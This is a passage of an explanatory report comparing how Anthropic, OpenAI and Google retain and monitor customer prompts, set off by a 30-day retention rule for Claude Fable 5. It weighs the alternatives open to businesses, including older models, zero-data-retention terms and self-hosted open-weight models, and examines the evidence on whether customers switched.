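| Open-weight model on the company's own machines | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody |

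OpenAI also had a 30-day retention period, and Google's developer API kept prompts for almost twice as long. But Anthropic's rule stood out because customers who already had an exemption from retention could not use that exemption with its best model, Claude Fable 5.

### Staying with an older Claude model

The easiest alternative was to stay on an older model such as Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic left existing zero-data-retention agreements in place. Customers who did this needed no new contract or software changes.

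Companies could also use more than one model. Many programmers use Claude through tools such as the code editor Cursor, which offer several suppliers' models in one menu. In *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models*, a post on Cursor's forum, a customer named rohlandj asked whether enabling Fable for a team would change how requests to other models were stored. The reply was that it would not, and that nothing would change for a team that never sent a request to Fable.

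A company could therefore use Fable on the code of its public website and Opus or an OpenAI model on a client's code, as long as its programmers picked the right model each time. This makes switching hard to count, because such a company has accepted the rule for some of its work and moved other work away from Fable.

### OpenAI before August

OpenAI already offered zero data retention (ZDR) when Fable 5 appeared. According to the June version of OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations could choose it. A company with OpenAI's approval could have moved its sensitive work to GPT-5.5 in June without OpenAI storing its text.

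OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) had much the same gaps as Anthropic's. It does not cover batch jobs, uploaded files or fine-tuning (training a model further on a customer's own examples), according to OpenAI's November guide to API data. OpenAI may hold encrypted data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, to avoid repeating work. If an agent passes text to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in.

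### OpenAI's August policy

On 19 August OpenAI wrote that it intended to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. It previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), the system meant to make this possible. OpenAI's existing checks under ZDR covered each interaction separately, and PSP extends them across related interactions.

Suppose a security firm uses an OpenAI model to test a client's network over a week. Under ZDR with PSP, the firm's prompts and outputs stay in storage that the firm must set up and control. OpenAI's automated systems read them and may detect an attack spread across a series of ordinary questions. The firm then receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity and decides whether to act against the account.

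OpenAI's staff cannot open the conversation, so they cannot see that the client had agreed to the test. The firm can investigate the alert using its own records and can send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal. The August post makes one exception, for images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images, and people review them, because American law requires it to report such material.

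The policy resembles Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) because the customer can hold the text and normally only software reads it. Both companies call the arrangement zero data retention (ZDR) even though a copy exists, because they count only copies they hold themselves. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research, who pointed out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

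The main difference is what happens after an alert. Under EFS, the customer's staff investigate, and Anthropic did not require them to report what they found. OpenAI gets its own signal, so it can act even if the customer ignores the alert. This is safer if the customer is careless or dishonest. But OpenAI may have to decide whether to suspend an account knowing only that the activity was, for example, "cyber" and "severe", which could hurt firms that do legitimate security work.

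In August, Gogia described the disagreement as one about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. About a week later, Anthropic announced a system that leaves both with the customer. Gogia also warned that ZDR moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer rather than removing it. The same is true of EFS.

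### Which company announced first

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that OpenAI's post came one day before Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plan. Anthropic made its own announcement on 1 September.

The order of the announcements is weak evidence of who had the idea first. Anthropic could not have consulted so many customers about EFS in under two weeks, and OpenAI was already testing PSP when it published the preview. Both had probably heard the same complaints from the same large companies.

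It is harder to establish which company delivered first. OpenAI planned to start introducing PSP in September, along with a technical white paper. Both had apparently appeared by November, when OpenAI's guide listed ZDR with PSP as an available control and referred to the paper. Anthropic opened its public beta that same month.

At the time of the two announcements, customers had to take much of what the suppliers said on trust. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objected that the supplier's software still has to unlock the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored, and that neither company had published an independent audit. In the conference abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy-infrastructure team at OpenAI, lists some possible answers, including confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed-off part of a machine,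 and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software is running there. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. The abstract does not establish that PSP uses any of these methods.

### Powers that OpenAI kept

The terms in OpenAI's November guide are less generous than those in its August post. The guide lets OpenAI make models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after notifying them in writing. Those customers can then fall under one of two other arrangements.

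Under "Private Retention with PSP", formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. No person may review the text unless the law requires it. In August, OpenAI described this kind of storage as encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. The guide's short description mentions encryption but not who holds the keys, so a customer should check that before relying on the August statement.

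"Safety Retention" goes further by letting OpenAI keep text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and letting its staff read it, if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It does not affect unflagged text.

OpenAI can impose a retention rule close to Anthropic's June rule on a single customer, whereas Anthropic applied its rule to every customer of a model, including those it had no reason to suspect. OpenAI's approach spares most companies, but a company that builds a product around OpenAI's zero data retention cannot be certain of having it on the next model.

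### Google's terms

Google was more lenient than either company towards large customers using ordinary Gemini models. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log a prompt if its classifiers detect suspicious activity, keep it for up to 90 days and let authorised employees assess it. Customers with a Google Cloud master agreement are exempt by default, so this applies only to customers on Google's standard online terms. In August those customers could apply for an exemption through a form, but the November version of the document no longer included it.

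The exemption alone does not give a company ZDR. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists other features that store data. Gemini caches customer data for up to 24 hours by default, and some models store part of the cache on disk. If a company connects Gemini to Google Search through the standard feature, Google keeps the queries for up to three days. The equivalent feature for Google Maps keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. The company can turn off caching, but it can avoid the other storage only by not using the Search and Maps features.

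Smaller developers who used Gemini through the developer API had stricter terms. In May, Google's *Additional usage policies* set a 55-day retention period for all prompts and outputs. Developers could request zero data retention (ZDR) for a particular project, and if Google approved, it removed the text and identifying details before writing its logs.

Between late August and late November, Google also introduced monitoring for its Google Frontier Models. In November the category contained one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), presumably a version with fewer restrictions on security work. Google may log all of the model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment, but it has no right to have people review them if the customer has a master agreement. The design is close to EFS, but the monitoring did not cover Google's general-purpose models, while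 Anthropic's rule covered Fable, which it sold to everyone.

Google Cloud also sells other companies' models, but a customer who switches to one of them to avoid 30-day storage could easily end up with it again. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days for models on its "Advanced AI" list. In August the list had only Claude models, but by November it also included OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. Zero data retention is off by default for these OpenAI models, and OpenAI has to approve it for each project, even if the customer already has approval for OpenAI's own API.

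A company that switched from Fable to a GPT model on Google Cloud and did nothing else would therefore still have its text stored for 30 days. It would, however, avoid a condition still in Google's November terms, which required Fable 5 customers to enable sharing of the stored data with Anthropic.

### Running an open-weight model

If a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no supplier receives the prompts. The company does not need to ask who can read flagged text, or worry that a supplier will change its terms or learn from the company's product plans. The model also keeps working if its developer withdraws it, which may have mattered as much as privacy after the June shutdown of Fable.

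Privacy depends on the whole system, not just the model. An agent that searches the web still sends its queries to a search company. Running a model on rented cloud servers puts the text on another company's hardware, even if that company has no right to look at it.

The clearest drawback of open-weight models is that even the best ones in 2026 were weaker than Fable 5. The difference may hardly matter for sorting customer complaints or summarising contracts. It matters more when an agent changes a very large codebase and each mistake can affect later steps. A company that considered Opus 4.8 good enough could also have used that model under ZDR, without buying any equipment.

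A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory before it processes any prompts. A company running it on chips that hold 192 gigabytes each needs at least six chips, and more to serve many employees at once or to keep working when a machine fails. The company pays for the chips even when no one is using the model.

As an invented example, suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on machines, electricity and staff to run its own system, and a hosted model costs an average of $5 per million tokens. The company would save money only if it processed more than 10 billion tokens a month. A software company whose agents run all day might use that many, but a law firm with 50 lawyers probably would not.

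If a company runs a model itself, its staff have to install and test new versions, fix security holes and respond to outages at night. They also have to do the safety monitoring that Anthropic or OpenAI would otherwise do. If someone steals an employee's login or an agent starts deleting files, no outside classifier will detect it. To find patterns across requests, the company has to log its own prompts, so it may still end up with a stored copy, but it decides how long to keep the log and who reads it.

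Customers can also have a cloud company run an open-weight model, which spares them the equipment and most of the specialist staff. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for the open models it hosts, but customers still have to trust Google with their text during processing.

### Stated plans and observed changes

Much of the reaction to the 30-day rule was about what people would or might do, such as Naveen Rao's "red line" and the rud.is commentary's prediction that regulated customers would leave. The founders who told the Wall Street Journal that they were looking at open-weight models may not have switched to them.

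There is less evidence of what companies did. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because they would have had to turn on retention, but it gave no number. It named one organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private test questions, which lose their value if AI developers can see them.

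The foundation's reason for refusing is unusually easy to isolate, because it had nothing to do with price, the government's order or competition from Anthropic. But the foundation is a tester, not a typical buyer, so its refusal is weak evidence about sales.

The reported restriction at Microsoft is more relevant to sales, and it was also over data retention. But it covered only Fable, so Microsoft had rejected one model while remaining an Anthropic customer. The restrictions reported in September at Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton are harder to interpret, because a company that distrusts both Anthropic and OpenAI has little reason to switch from one to the other.

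The Wall Street Journal read OpenAI's August preview as a bid for business from companies unhappy with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The Next Web also cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. Their testing doesn't mean that either company switched, since large companies often buy from several suppliers and test what each one offers.

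None of these accounts includes a sales figure, and counting lost customers would not be enough to calculate one. A bank that stayed on Opus remained an Anthropic customer but may have spent less than it would have on Fable. Another bank may have used Fable for public documents and sent only its confidential work to OpenAI.

Fable's total usage also would not show whether customers left over the retention rule, because the June shutdown, the false alarms that followed it, the price and the temporary ZDR from September could all have affected usage.

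Anthropic could get a better estimate by using its billing records to compare customers who had ZDR before June with those on standard terms. Both groups faced the same prices, shutdown and false alarms, but only the ZDR customers had to accept a new stored copy of their data. If they took up Fable much more slowly in July and August, then caught up after receiving temporary ZDR in September, the retention rule would be the likely cause. Banks and hospitals may be slow to adopt any new model, so Anthropic would also have to check how quickly the same customers had moved to earlier versions of Opus.

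Published accounts of refusals establish that the 30-day retention rule kept some organisations from using Fable, but its effect on Anthropic's sales is unknown.
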